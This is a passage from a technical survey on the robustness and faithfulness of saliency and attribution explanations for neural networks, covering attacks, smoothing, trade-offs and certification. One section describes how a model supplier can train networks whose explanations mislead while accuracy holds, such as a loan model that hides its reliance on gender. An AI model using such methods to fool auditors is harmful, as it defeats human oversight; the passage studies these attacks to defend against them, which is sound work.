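Deliberate attacks give only a lower limit on the worst case, so a defence can appear to stabilise the map when it has only made the attack fail. Suppose the largest possible change in the map is 0.6 for both a standard and a defended network. If the attack finds the full 0.6 on the standard network but only 0.1 on the defended one, the defended network's map will appear six times as stable. An attack on a ReLU network can fail in this way if it uses exact derivatives instead of substituting Softplus.

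Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size is a useful check. If the noise changes the explanation more, the attack hasn't found the worst case, as may have happened with integrated gradients in the learning-rate study by Mehrpanah and colleagues. An attack that passes this check can still miss the worst case, because attacks that target the ranking directly, or that warp the image instead of adding to its pixels, can succeed where the usual ones fail.

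### When the attacker trains the model

Many people download or buy a model, so the supplier controls its training. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) showed that a supplier can change a model's explanations while keeping most of its accuracy. Heo, Joo and Moon continued training standard ImageNet networks with an extra loss term that rewarded misleading maps. In one test, they made Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer, highlight the border of the picture regardless of its content. This worked on 97% of 10,000 validation images for a ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2%.

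They also checked whether the network had changed what it relied on. For a different manipulated network, they disturbed regions of the image in the order given by the original map, and the prediction deteriorated almost exactly as it had before the manipulation. The regions the new map highlighted mattered less than random ones. The network apparently still used much the same evidence, and the explanation had become wrong.

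Anders, Pasliev and colleagues explain why this is possible in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). Real data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, often pictured as a thin surface called the data manifold. Training and testing determine how the model's output changes along that surface, but hardly constrain how it changes in directions away from it. The gradient measures change in every direction, so someone can change most of it without altering any prediction on real data.

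Their simplest example is a loan model with a score of 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, which discriminates heavily by gender. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every real applicant, adding 1,000 times this expression to the score changes no decision. But the gradient with respect to gender, income and taxes changes from $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, so gender now looks irrelevant.

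Anders and colleagues prove a general version for any classifier with bounded gradients. If the data lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional input space, there is another classifier that gives identical outputs on the data but whose gradient map matches a chosen target. The mean squared error of the match is at most $d/D$, once the scores are suitably scaled. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values, a data dimension of 30 would give an error of at most 0.01. In experiments on three image datasets, they trained networks whose maps showed the number 42 for every image, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

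A user's plan to rely on robust training is no help here, because the supplier has already done the training. The supplier can even include adversarial training. Heo and colleagues manipulated an adversarially trained ResNet-50 while continuing its adversarial training, and its accuracy on both clean and attacked images held steady. (They showed this only for Grad-CAM, so it doesn't tell us how freely a supplier could rewrite a robust network's saliency maps.)

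Testing the maps for stability may not help either. A map that always highlights the edges of the picture would score perfectly on every measure that compares maps before and after a perturbation. Tests of prediction robustness can catch crude manipulations, such as the one in the loan example, where an error of 0.001 in the tax figure shifts the score by 1, more than the weight on gender. A less exaggerated manipulation would be harder to notice.

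Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the map that points away from the data. In the loan example, this means subtracting each gradient's component along $(0, 0.4, -1)$. The original and manipulated gradients then both become about $(0.90, 0.09, 0.03)$, and gender is again the most important feature.

Nobody knows the exact data surface for images, so the researchers estimate it from each image's nearest neighbours or with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the data. The corrected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike, and they were considerably harder to manipulate when the supplier trained the network to defeat the correction. But estimating the surface for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and the researchers describe doing so for ImageNet as expensive and challenging.

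### Smoothing a manipulated model

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby inputs, may be an easier remedy. Heo and colleagues found it much harder to fool than a plain saliency map. To make the SmoothGrad maps of a VGG-19 network look convincingly wrong, they had to accept a drop of about 10 percentage points in top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring classes).

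A later test was less encouraging. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) followed Heo and colleagues in training networks whose input gradients pointed to the top left corner of every image, with no loss of accuracy. They used a version of MNIST with digits placed at random among decoys, so they knew which pixels carried the relevant information. The table gives the overlap between those pixels and the top-ranked ones, where 1 is a perfect match. FullGrad combines input gradients with contributions from the network's bias terms.

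| Method | Ordinary network | Manipulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| FullGrad | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Distractor Erasure Tuning | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The manipulation targeted only the input gradient, but it also made SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps uninterpretable. FullGrad withstood it here but not on chest X-rays, where its overlap fell from 0.53 to almost zero. The X-ray results show little about SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, which scored close to zero even on the ordinary network. Manipulating SmoothGrad maps may have reduced accuracy so much more in the earlier study because ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave a network less freedom to change its explanations without losing accuracy.

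Distractor Erasure Tuning, the team's own method, retrains the received model so that its output stays the same when a uniform colour replaces the irrelevant parts of an image. It learns which parts are irrelevant during the retraining. On the X-rays, its overlap fell from 0.82 to 0.63 under manipulation, still far better than the alternatives. A user who has full access to the model and suitable data can therefore repair some of the damage by further training. This robustness differs in kind from what adversarial training provides, and Bhalla and colleagues don't test whether adversarial training after delivery would also work.

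### Where robust training fits among the defences

Noppel and Wressnegger's 2024 review of attacks on explanations, *SoK*, distinguishes attackers who change the input, those who change the model and those who control the whole system. An attacker who controls the whole system can take the prediction from a biased model and the explanation from an unbiased one, and no way of training either model prevents this.

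They classify curvature penalties, weight decay and adversarial training for explanations as robust training, and Softplus as a choice of architecture. Whoever builds the model can use both approaches. For a model from someone else, they recommend validating and cleaning it before use, for instance by pruning it and fine-tuning it on trusted data. They knew of no work on cleaning models specifically to remove attacks on explanations, and were unsure whether existing techniques would work when the attacker has left the predictions intact. They also note that projecting maps onto the data surface relies only on the dataset, so it can help against a manipulated model.

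The review also finds that researchers use the same phrase for different kinds of robustness. Some limit the change in the map relative to the change in the input, as Wang and colleagues do. Others limit the total change within a fixed distance, and many consider only inputs with the same predicted class. A limit on the relative change also limits the total change within a fixed distance, but the reverse isn't true, because a map can make a small jump between two nearly identical inputs.

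These definitions can also conflict. Requiring stable maps only while the label stays the same suits a defender who expects attribution attacks. It doesn't cover an attacker who changes both the label and the map, so the defender might require stability across labels as well. But some attackers want to change the label and keep the original explanation so that nothing looks wrong, and a map that stays stable across labels helps them.

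## Whether a stable explanation is still a faithful one

An explanation can be perfectly stable and still useless. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the least sensitive explanation is a constant one, which gives every input the same scores, so a user learns nothing about the model from it. A defence therefore also has to keep the explanation faithful to what the model uses to make its prediction. Whether making an explanation more stable makes it less faithful depends on how we measure faithfulness and on whether the defence changes the explanation or the model.

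### Two measures and one example

To measure stability, Yeh and colleagues use max-sensitivity, here for perturbations up to length $r$:

$$\text{SENS}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|A(x') - A(x)\|$$

For faithfulness, they use the map to predict the effect of a substantial change. If we subtract $I$ from the input, the map predicts that the output will fall by $I^\top A(x)$. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

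$$\text{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top A(x) - (S(x) - S(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The result depends on which changes $I$ we average over. The gradient is the best possible map for vanishingly small changes to one feature at a time, but often not for larger changes.

The function $S(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ shows the difference between a stable explanation and a faithful one. Its gradient is $(1,0)$ where $x_1$ is larger and $(0,1)$ where $x_2$ is larger. At a tie, half of SmoothGrad's noisy copies of the input fall on each side, so the smoothed map is $(0.5, 0.5)$. This map hardly changes near the tie, but it doesn't match the gradient on either side.

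The table compares the two maps at $(1, 1.01)$, using SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$. The changes $I$ are normal noise with standard deviation $s$ in each feature, and the infidelities are divided by $s^2$.

| Size of the changes, $s$ | Gradient (0, 1) | SmoothGrad (0.47, 0.53) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The gradient has zero infidelity for changes too small to reach the tie. For changes much larger than the distance to the tie, SmoothGrad has half the gradient's infidelity. A constant map of $(0.5, 0.5)$ would do about as well as SmoothGrad here, but it does worse at $(1, 3)$, where only the second feature matters. With $s = 0.1$, the constant map scores 0.5 there, while the gradient and SmoothGrad both score zero.

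### Unstable maps and unsteady models

The output of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is 1.01 at both $(1, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 1)$, but the gradient map changes from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$. According to the gradient map at $(1.01, 1)$, lowering the first feature by 0.5 should lower the output by 0.5. The output actually falls by only 0.01, because the second feature is then the larger one.

Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the map's predictions change much more between two nearby inputs than the model's outputs do, both at those inputs and after subtracting $I$ from each. Then the map must predict badly for at least one of the two inputs, which makes it an unfaithful explanation there.

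A stable explanation can be unfaithful when the model itself is unstable. For example, a model might output $x_1$ when a third feature is above 0.5, and $10 + x_2$ otherwise. With $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, lowering the third feature from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the output from 1 to 11, and the gradient map changes from $(1,0,0)$ to $(0,1,0)$. Each map correctly predicts the effect of changing the first two features on its own side of the switch. Averaging them would give a more stable map that is wrong on both sides. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation should show such a discontinuity, and that we should demand robust scores only when the model is robust.

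### When smoothing improves both

Yeh and colleagues show that a smoothed map is at most as sensitive as the original map is on average over the noisy copies. They also bound its infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}(\bar A, x) \;\le\; \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,\text{INFD}(A, x+\eta)$$

Here $\bar A$ is the smoothed map and $\eta$ is the smoothing noise. $C_1$ is small if the model responds to $I$ in much the same way at every noisy copy while the maps at those copies predict the response badly. $C_2$ is at most 1 and is lower when the maps' errors cancel. If the fraction is below 1, the smoothed map has lower infidelity than the maps at the noisy copies have on average.

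The theorem allows $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, but the proof works only below 0.25, where the denominator is positive. At the tie of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, $C_2$ is 0.5. With changes ten times as large as the smoothing noise, $C_1$ is about 0.01 and the fraction about 0.62, so smoothing must help. With changes the same size as the noise, $C_1$ is about 0.36 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Smoothing in fact loses that comparison: the smoothed map's infidelity at the tie is $0.5s^2$, and the gradient averages $0.36s^2$ over the noisy copies. (The earlier table is kinder to smoothing because it looks only at a point next to the tie, where the gradient does badly.)

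Their toy example is a function whose gradient alternates between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in narrow stripes. At $(20, 11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1,0)$, so the second feature gets zero attribution. Yet raising that feature by 4, to 15.9, raises the output by 2, to 18. A heavily smoothed map of $(0.5, 0.5)$ predicts exactly this rise.

In experiments by Yeh and colleagues, smoothing saliency maps on MNIST cut sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet it halved sensitivity but lowered infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. As they widened the smoothing radius on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose, so too much smoothing made the maps less faithful. The most faithful map on ImageNet, which they had optimised to predict the effect of removing square patches, was also the most sensitive they tested.

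Lower infidelity didn't always help people either. Sixteen participants had to work out whether a classifier relied on a picture or on the caption beside it. SmoothGrad reduced the saliency map's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 but only raised their accuracy from 47% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. With a map optimised for this choice, they were right 88% of the time.

### Free for a robust model, costly for a fixed one

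Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a robust model gives robust explanations "for free". Smoothing a model that isn't robust with a kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust but can make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* also finds that making a saliency map more robust makes it less accurate.

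The "free" half of the title applies to someone who already has a robust model or would train one anyway. Robust has to mean more than steady predictions or small gradients, since $\sqrt{x^2 + e^2}$ has a small gradient but an explanation map that changes sign at zero. Tiejin Chen tested the common belief that robust classifiers also have robust explanations, and found the two decoupled, in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* The other half of the title applies to anyone who smooths the explanation of a fixed model. Tan and Tian say the trade-off holds for any model, so smoothing a robust model's maps further can also make them less faithful.

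This seems to contradict Yeh and colleagues, who found that smoothing can improve both properties. Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of faithfulness. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, note that Tan and Tian's measure reduces to gradient matching when the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance Euclidean:

$$\int \|A(x) - \nabla S(x)\|^2\,dx$$

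The saliency map scores a perfect zero by this definition, so any smoothing that changes it must make it less faithful. Infidelity measured with large perturbations does not automatically favor the gradient in this way. Users who want to know how the model reacts to tiny changes should therefore expect a trade-off between stability and faithfulness, but those interested in larger changes may not face one.

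A similar dispute arises over non-robust features. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that its smoothing method slightly lowered some explanations' scores on standard faithfulness tests but raised them on tests that add noise. It suggests that the unsmoothed maps had overfitted to non-robust features. But standard networks often rely on such features, as Tsipras and colleagues argued. When they do, a map that leaves those features out is less faithful to the model, even if it looks reasonable.

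### Choosing the balance openly

Tadesse and colleagues think users should set the balance between faithfulness and robustness themselves. Citing earlier user studies, they say people auditing a model for compliance do better with faithful explanations, while people asking "what if" questions do better with robust ones. SmoothGrad's noise level is a poor way to set this balance, because changing it can affect both properties in unintuitive ways. Their method instead finds the attribution scores that minimise a weighted sum of losses, including one for unfaithfulness and one for differences between the attribution maps of similar inputs.

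With only the inputs $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$ of the maximum function, and gradients $g_1 = (1,0)$ and $g_2 = (0,1)$, a simple version of the problem is

$$\min_{A_1, A_2}\; \lambda_F\big(\|A_1 - g_1\|^2 + \|A_2 - g_2\|^2\big) + \lambda_R\,\|A_1 - A_2\|^2$$

The solution is $A_1 = (1-t,\, t)$ and $A_2 = (t,\, 1-t)$, with $t = \lambda_R/(\lambda_F + 2\lambda_R)$. With no weight on robustness, each map equals its gradient. Equal weights give $(0.67, 0.33)$ and $(0.33, 0.67)$, and as the robustness weight grows, both maps approach $(0.5, 0.5)$.

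The weights make the compromise visible but don't protect against an attacker. When requests for explanations arrive one at a time, the method penalises the average difference between maps, whereas an attacker looks for the largest difference.

### Changing the model instead

If the model curves less, its gradient can become more stable and more faithful together. A limit $L$ on the Hessian's norm throughout the relevant region limits how far the gradient can change, as in the second bound of Dombrowski and colleagues. Yeh and colleagues show that it also limits the gradient map's infidelity:

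$$\text{INFD} \le \frac{L^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|I\|^4$$

A linear model has $L = 0$. Its attribution map is the same for every input and is exactly right, so a constant explanation is uninformative only if the model is nonlinear. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also concludes that robustness and faithfulness need not conflict.

Yeh and colleagues expect adversarial training to lower curvature, based on the same kind of second-order bound on the loss that Wang and colleagues considered. But the bound only limits the loss from above, so training can lower the adversarial loss while the Hessian stays large.

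They also compared a standard MNIST network with the adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues:

| Map | Infidelity, standard | Infidelity, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| Optimised for square patches | 0.46 | 0.06 |

Infidelity was 7 to 9 times lower on the robust network than on the standard one for all four maps, even the one optimised for this measure. This is most likely because the robust network's output changes less when the input is perturbed. Multiplying a model's scores by 0.36 would also divide every infidelity by about 8, but no map would explain the model any better. Relative to the optimised map, the saliency map did no better on the robust network (6.0 times the infidelity) than on the standard one (5.3 times).

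The sensitivity results have a different problem. The saliency map's sensitivity fell from 2.32 for the standard network to 0.21, but Yeh and colleagues say they scaled the maps to length one, and two such maps can't be more than 2 apart. They must have calculated the 2.32 in some other way.

Even if robust training makes a map more faithful, the map is faithful to a different model. A hospital that used a standard network last year can't explain last year's diagnoses with maps from its robust replacement. The replacement may also be less accurate, as with the Imagenette network that lost 25 percentage points. A smoothed explanation also describes a different function. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) call this function a surrogate model in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, and they measure how far various methods distort the original explanation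 as an "explanation gap". If the user deploys the robustly trained model, however, there is no such gap, because the map describes the function that makes the predictions.

Theory suggests that the clearer maps do reflect a change in the model. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that for two-layer ReLU networks, adversarial training acts as an implicit penalty that favors sparse solutions. This extends the one-layer result of Chalasani and colleagues to networks with a hidden layer.

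### Recent tests on robust models

*Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of image recognition for vehicles, ran the feature-removal test of faithfulness on standard, adversarially trained and pruned networks. For both saliency maps and integrated gradients, the adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped sharply as the first half of the features were removed, while the standard network's curve was almost flat. The study takes the flat curve as a sign that the standard network's maps are unfaithful. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean images much more than pruning did. Rastogi's team found far smaller and less consistent gains.

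A steeper drop is only weak evidence of a more faithful map, because some networks are more sensitive than others to any missing pixels. The fair comparison is between removing the top pixels and removing random ones, using the same network. The results also depend on the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and whether the score tracks the predicted class or the true one, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that common tests often rank attribution methods differently. The review's explanation is that images with missing parts may not resemble anything in the training data.

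Stronger evidence that robust training simplifies the model comes from language models and doesn't involve attribution maps of the input. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) looked for circuits, the sets of internal connections that reproduce a given behaviour, in this case working out which person in a sentence is the indirect object. The main adversarially trained model needed a quarter as many connections as its standard counterpart to reach 90% faithfulness, and an eighth as many to reach 95%. At low to moderate faithfulness, its circuit was no smaller.

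## What has been proved and certified

A certificate proves that, for a given input, no perturbation up to a certain size can break a stated property, which a failed attack cannot show. Published guarantees cover quite different properties, and some hold only on average.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) certifies how many of the top-ranked features stay at the top. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* certifies individual pixels. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong) and *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) study whether the prediction stays the same when the model sees only part of the input. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and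 colleagues, 2024) bounds how often similar inputs get similar explanations.

| Work | Object certified | Perturbation allowed | Proof | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Number of top features of a smoothed map that stay on top | Any change up to a given L2 length | Statistical | 8,192 gradients per image |
| *Pixel-level Certified Explanations* | Each pixel's place inside or outside the top $K$% of a smoothed map | Any change up to a given L2 length | Statistical | 100 attribution maps per image |
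| Xue and colleagues | A smoothed model's prediction from the selected features | Any addition of up to $r$ features | Deterministic | Several predictions per input, and some accuracy |
| Jin and colleagues | Share of additions that leave the prediction unchanged | Random additions of up to $r$ features | Statistical | About 150 predictions per explanation |
| Khan and colleagues | Share of similar pairs of inputs with similar explanations | Pairs drawn from the data | Deterministic, but relies on an estimated property of the model | Predictions for many pairs of inputs |

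Only the first two rows cover an attacker who can change the input in any direction, and both apply to a smoothed map.

### How many top features survive

Levine and colleagues start with any attribution method whose scores lie between 0 and 1, and average its maps over noisy copies of the input. Let $\bar A_i(x)$ be the average score of feature $i$. Their main lemma uses the normal quantile function $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.67$. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and any perturbation $\delta$,

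$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\bar A_i(x+\delta)) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar A_i(x))\big| \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

An attacker with an L2 budget $\rho$ can therefore lower one feature by at most $\rho/\sigma$ on this scale and raise another by the same amount. Feature $i$ stays ahead of feature $j$ if

$$\Phi^{-1}(\bar A_i(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar A_j(x)) \ge \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.03$, the gap has to be 0.3, so a feature scoring 0.90 stays ranked above every feature scoring 0.83 or less.

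A large enough gap between the 80th and 120th features certifies that at least 80 of the top 100 survive. If fewer than 80 survived, at least 21 newcomers would enter the top 100, and at least one of them would originally have ranked 121st or lower. But the gap keeps all of the first 80 features ahead of that newcomer, so they would also be in the top 100, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than 80 survived.

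The averages have to be estimated, which adds a margin of error that must hold for all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image at once. With the 50 noisy copies usual for SmoothGrad, the margin is 0.395 at 95% confidence, so two features would need scores at least 0.79 apart even without an attack. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the margin to 0.031. With this margin, the feature scoring 0.90 in the example above stays ahead of features scoring up to 0.76 instead of 0.83.

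Even so, the certificates for ordinary SmoothGrad were vacuous. A variant that averages squared gradients did no better, and its largest certificate covered 0.023% of the top features. Sparsified SmoothGrad therefore converts each noisy copy's map to ones and zeros before averaging, setting the largest gradients (say the top 10%) to 1 and the rest to 0. A feature's score is then the share of noisy copies in which it reached the top group. A milder version that only clips the top 1% of scores gave certificates nearly as large. This suggests that a few huge gradients caused the problem, because rescaling the map then squeezes all the other scores towards zero and leaves tiny gaps between them.

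Sparsifying also gives a certificate for single features. If 10% of the features get a 1 in each noisy copy, at most 20% can have an average score of 0.5 or more. With the noise, budget and number of copies from the example, a feature that reaches the top 10% in at least half of the copies certifiably stays within the top 31%.

The ImageNet test used a ResNet-50, 64 images and the top 20% of the features. Sparsified SmoothGrad gave useful certificates in this test, but for a small budget of $\rho = 0.03$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This budget is enough to change about 58 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level out of 255.

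A larger certificate also doesn't mean a map is harder to attack in practice. On CIFAR-10, the clipped version withstood attacks much better than SmoothGrad, but only about as well as the squared-gradient variant, which had practically no certificate.

### Certifying one pixel at a time

A count of surviving features doesn't tell a user which parts of the heatmap to trust. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations*, presented in 2025, borrows a technique from image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. The procedure has four steps:

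1. Compute an attribution map for each of 100 noisy copies of the image.
2. In each map, label the top $K$% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. For every pixel, count the votes for each label.
4. Certify the label if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and abstain otherwise.

The method needs only the finished maps, so it works for any attribution method and any classifier. A certified label holds for every perturbation shorter than

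$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

The lemma of Levine and colleagues shows where this comes from. A perturbation of length $R$ can lower the share by at most $R/\sigma$ on the quantile scale. This takes a share of $\tau$ down to $\Phi^{-1} = 0$, which is exactly half of the votes. Within $R$ the majority therefore can't change. (A fresh vote on the perturbed image could still fall below $\tau$, in which case the method would abstain. The theorem in the paper promises the same output, which is slightly too strong.)

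The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ illustrates both abstention and certification. With the saliency map, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $K = 50$, one of the two features is marked important in each noisy copy. At $(1, 1.01)$ the first feature gets 52% of the votes, and the method abstains. At $(1, 1.2)$ it gets 83%, which gives a certified radius of $0.15 \times 0.94 = 0.14$, exactly the distance to the crease where $x_1 = x_2$.

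With the paper's default settings, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is

$$R = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

A radius of 0.10 is very small for an image. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 = 1.52$, or 15 times the radius. An attacker limited to 0.10 could change about 650 values by 1/255. As with the SmoothGrad bound, covering a length of 1.52 would take noise with a standard deviation of more than twice the pixel range.

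Raising the threshold doesn't help either. When the researchers set $\tau = 0.95$, every method's certified share dropped to zero. They attributed this to the number of samples, and a simple calculation supports that explanation. If a pixel's true share were 95%, all 100 copies would agree about 0.6% of the time, which exceeds the paper's error limit of 0.1%. Even a unanimous vote of 100 therefore can't certify a pixel at this threshold. At the default threshold, a single pixel needs at least 89 of the 100 votes.

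Within the certified radius, no attack, known or unknown, can turn a certified important pixel into an unimportant one. An attacker can still reorder pixels inside the top $K$%, alter the pixels where the method abstained, and change the original map, since the guarantee covers only the vote.

### Which maps earn certificates

The study applied the procedure to 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, a wide ResNet-50, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16. It used 100 images that two of the networks classified with high confidence. (Layer-wise relevance propagation and one other method didn't run on the transformer.)

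For maps over the input pixels, the certified share was close to zero for all the methods that pass gradients back to the input, including saliency maps and integrated gradients, except layer-wise relevance propagation. RISE had the highest certified share. It covers the image with random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible. With the paper's 6,000 masks and 100 noisy copies of the image, one certified map needs 600,000 predictions.

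Every method had more pixels certified when it produced a coarse map from the network's last spatial layer. Gradients at that layer had some of the highest shares of certified pixels on the convolutional networks, but their maps were nearly constant grids. In a test with four pictures arranged in a square, they placed the important pixels in the right picture no more often than chance. Input-level saliency maps had few certified pixels, but those were mostly in the right picture.

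A high certified share is also easier to reach when $K$ is small. If a method ranked the pixels at random for every noisy copy, then with $K = 5$ each pixel would be unimportant in 95% of the copies, and enough copies would certify the whole map as unimportant. With $K = 50$ the vote would split evenly and the method would abstain everywhere. When a method reports a high certified share at a small $K$, it is therefore necessary to check how many pixels it certifies as important.

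### Certifying the prediction instead of the map

Xue, Jin and their colleagues use "stability" differently. They turn an explanation into a set of selected features, hide everything else and run the model on the selected features alone. The explanation is stable if revealing more features doesn't change the model's prediction.

Xue and colleagues show how this can fail. A vision transformer labelled a picture "goldfish", and kept the label with 96% confidence when given only the quarter of the image that SHAP had selected. (SHAP scores a feature by its average effect on the output when it is added to different subsets of the other features.) Revealing one more patch of 28 by 28 pixels changed the label to "axolotl".

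Their remedy, Multiplicative Smoothing, averages the model's output over random masks that keep each feature with probability $q$. If someone reveals one more feature, only a share $q$ of the masked copies include it, so no class probability can change by more than $q$. If the two highest class probabilities are $g_A$ and $g_B$, the prediction survives any addition of up to

$$r = \frac{g_A - g_B}{2q}$$

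features. Adding random noise to the mask instead would not work as well, because features that should be hidden would become partly visible. The masks come from a small structured set, so the average can be exact and the certificate deterministic.

The certificates cover very few added features. With $q = 1/4$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 1.6, so the certificate covers adding one feature to the explanation. Even complete confidence would allow only two. A smaller $q$ certifies more additions but hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy. Xue and colleagues describe this loss as small, but Jin and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later called the trade-off severe.

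The 2025 paper replaces the guarantee for every addition with soft stability, the share of additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. This can be estimated by trying random additions on the original model, without any smoothing. For an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1 - \gamma$, the number of trials needed is

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, this is 150 trials, however large the model or the image.

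The same paper offers a sampling test for "hard" stability, meaning that no addition changes the prediction. If 22 random additions in a row leave it unchanged, then with 90% confidence at most a tenth of all additions would change it. This still allows exceptions, which someone could look for deliberately. Random sampling also favours large additions, because there are far more of them. When 49 of 196 image patches are selected and $r = 10$, about 93% of the possible additions contain exactly 10 patches, so a single patch that flips the label would hardly affect the test.

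In tests on 2,000 ImageNet images, explanations from LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability than gradient-based ones, and all of them were more stable than a random selection. The methods differed less clearly on short texts.

Jin and colleagues also found that light smoothing is useful even when it provides no certificate. Keeping at least half of the features in each mask generally made predictions more stable while largely preserving accuracy. Stability improved most clearly in the two ResNets, while the transformers lost less accuracy, probably because their training already involves random masking. Light smoothing balances accuracy and stability better than the heavy smoothing that the earlier certificates need.

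A theorem supports the result. If an unsmoothed model's guaranteed stability is 60%, keeping half of the features raises the guarantee to 80%, because the gap to 100% shrinks in proportion to $q$, the fraction of features kept. This assumes that the distance to the decision boundary stays the same, though smoothing can reduce it. The experiment on mild smoothing used randomly selected features, so it measures the model's stability on partial images more than the quality of any attribution method.

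None of this prevents an attribution attack. Take a classifier that outputs "yes" when $\max(x_1, x_2) > 0.5$. At $(1, 1.01)$ the saliency map selects the second feature, and the output is "yes" with or without the first. At $(1.01, 1)$ it selects the first feature, and the output is "yes" with or without the second. Both explanations are stable in this sense, even though changing each feature by 0.01 replaces one with the other.

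### Similar explanations for similar inputs

Khan and colleagues return to the attribution scores and ask how they behave over a whole dataset. Draw two inputs at random from the data, and consider only pairs at most $r$ apart. Explainer astuteness is the probability that their explanations differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs:

$$\Pr\big[\,\|A(x) - A(x')\| \le \lambda\|x - x'\| \;\big|\; \|x - x'\| \le r\,\big]$$

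Similarly, they call the model probabilistically Lipschitz if its output changes by at most $L\|x - x'\|$ for a share $1 - \alpha$ of such pairs. For SHAP and methods that remove one feature at a time, they prove that the astuteness is then at least about $1 - \alpha$, with $\lambda = 2L\sqrt{d}$ for inputs with $d$ features. For RISE, they prove it only when the Lipschitz condition holds for every pair, with $\lambda = L\sqrt{d}$.

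For methods that remove one feature, the score of feature $i$ is the output at $x$ minus the output with that feature set to zero. Between two inputs, each of these outputs changes by at most $L$ times the distance, so the score changes by at most $2L$ times the distance. Combining the scores of all $d$ features multiplies this bound by $\sqrt{d}$.

A small Lipschitz constant stabilises explanations built from outputs, so that part of the O($L$) claim holds. It gives no such guarantee for saliency maps, because their scores are slopes. For $\sqrt{x^2 + e^2}$ with $e = 0.001$, the slope changes sign between $x = -0.01$ and $x = 0.01$, but the score from removing the feature is 0.009 at both points.

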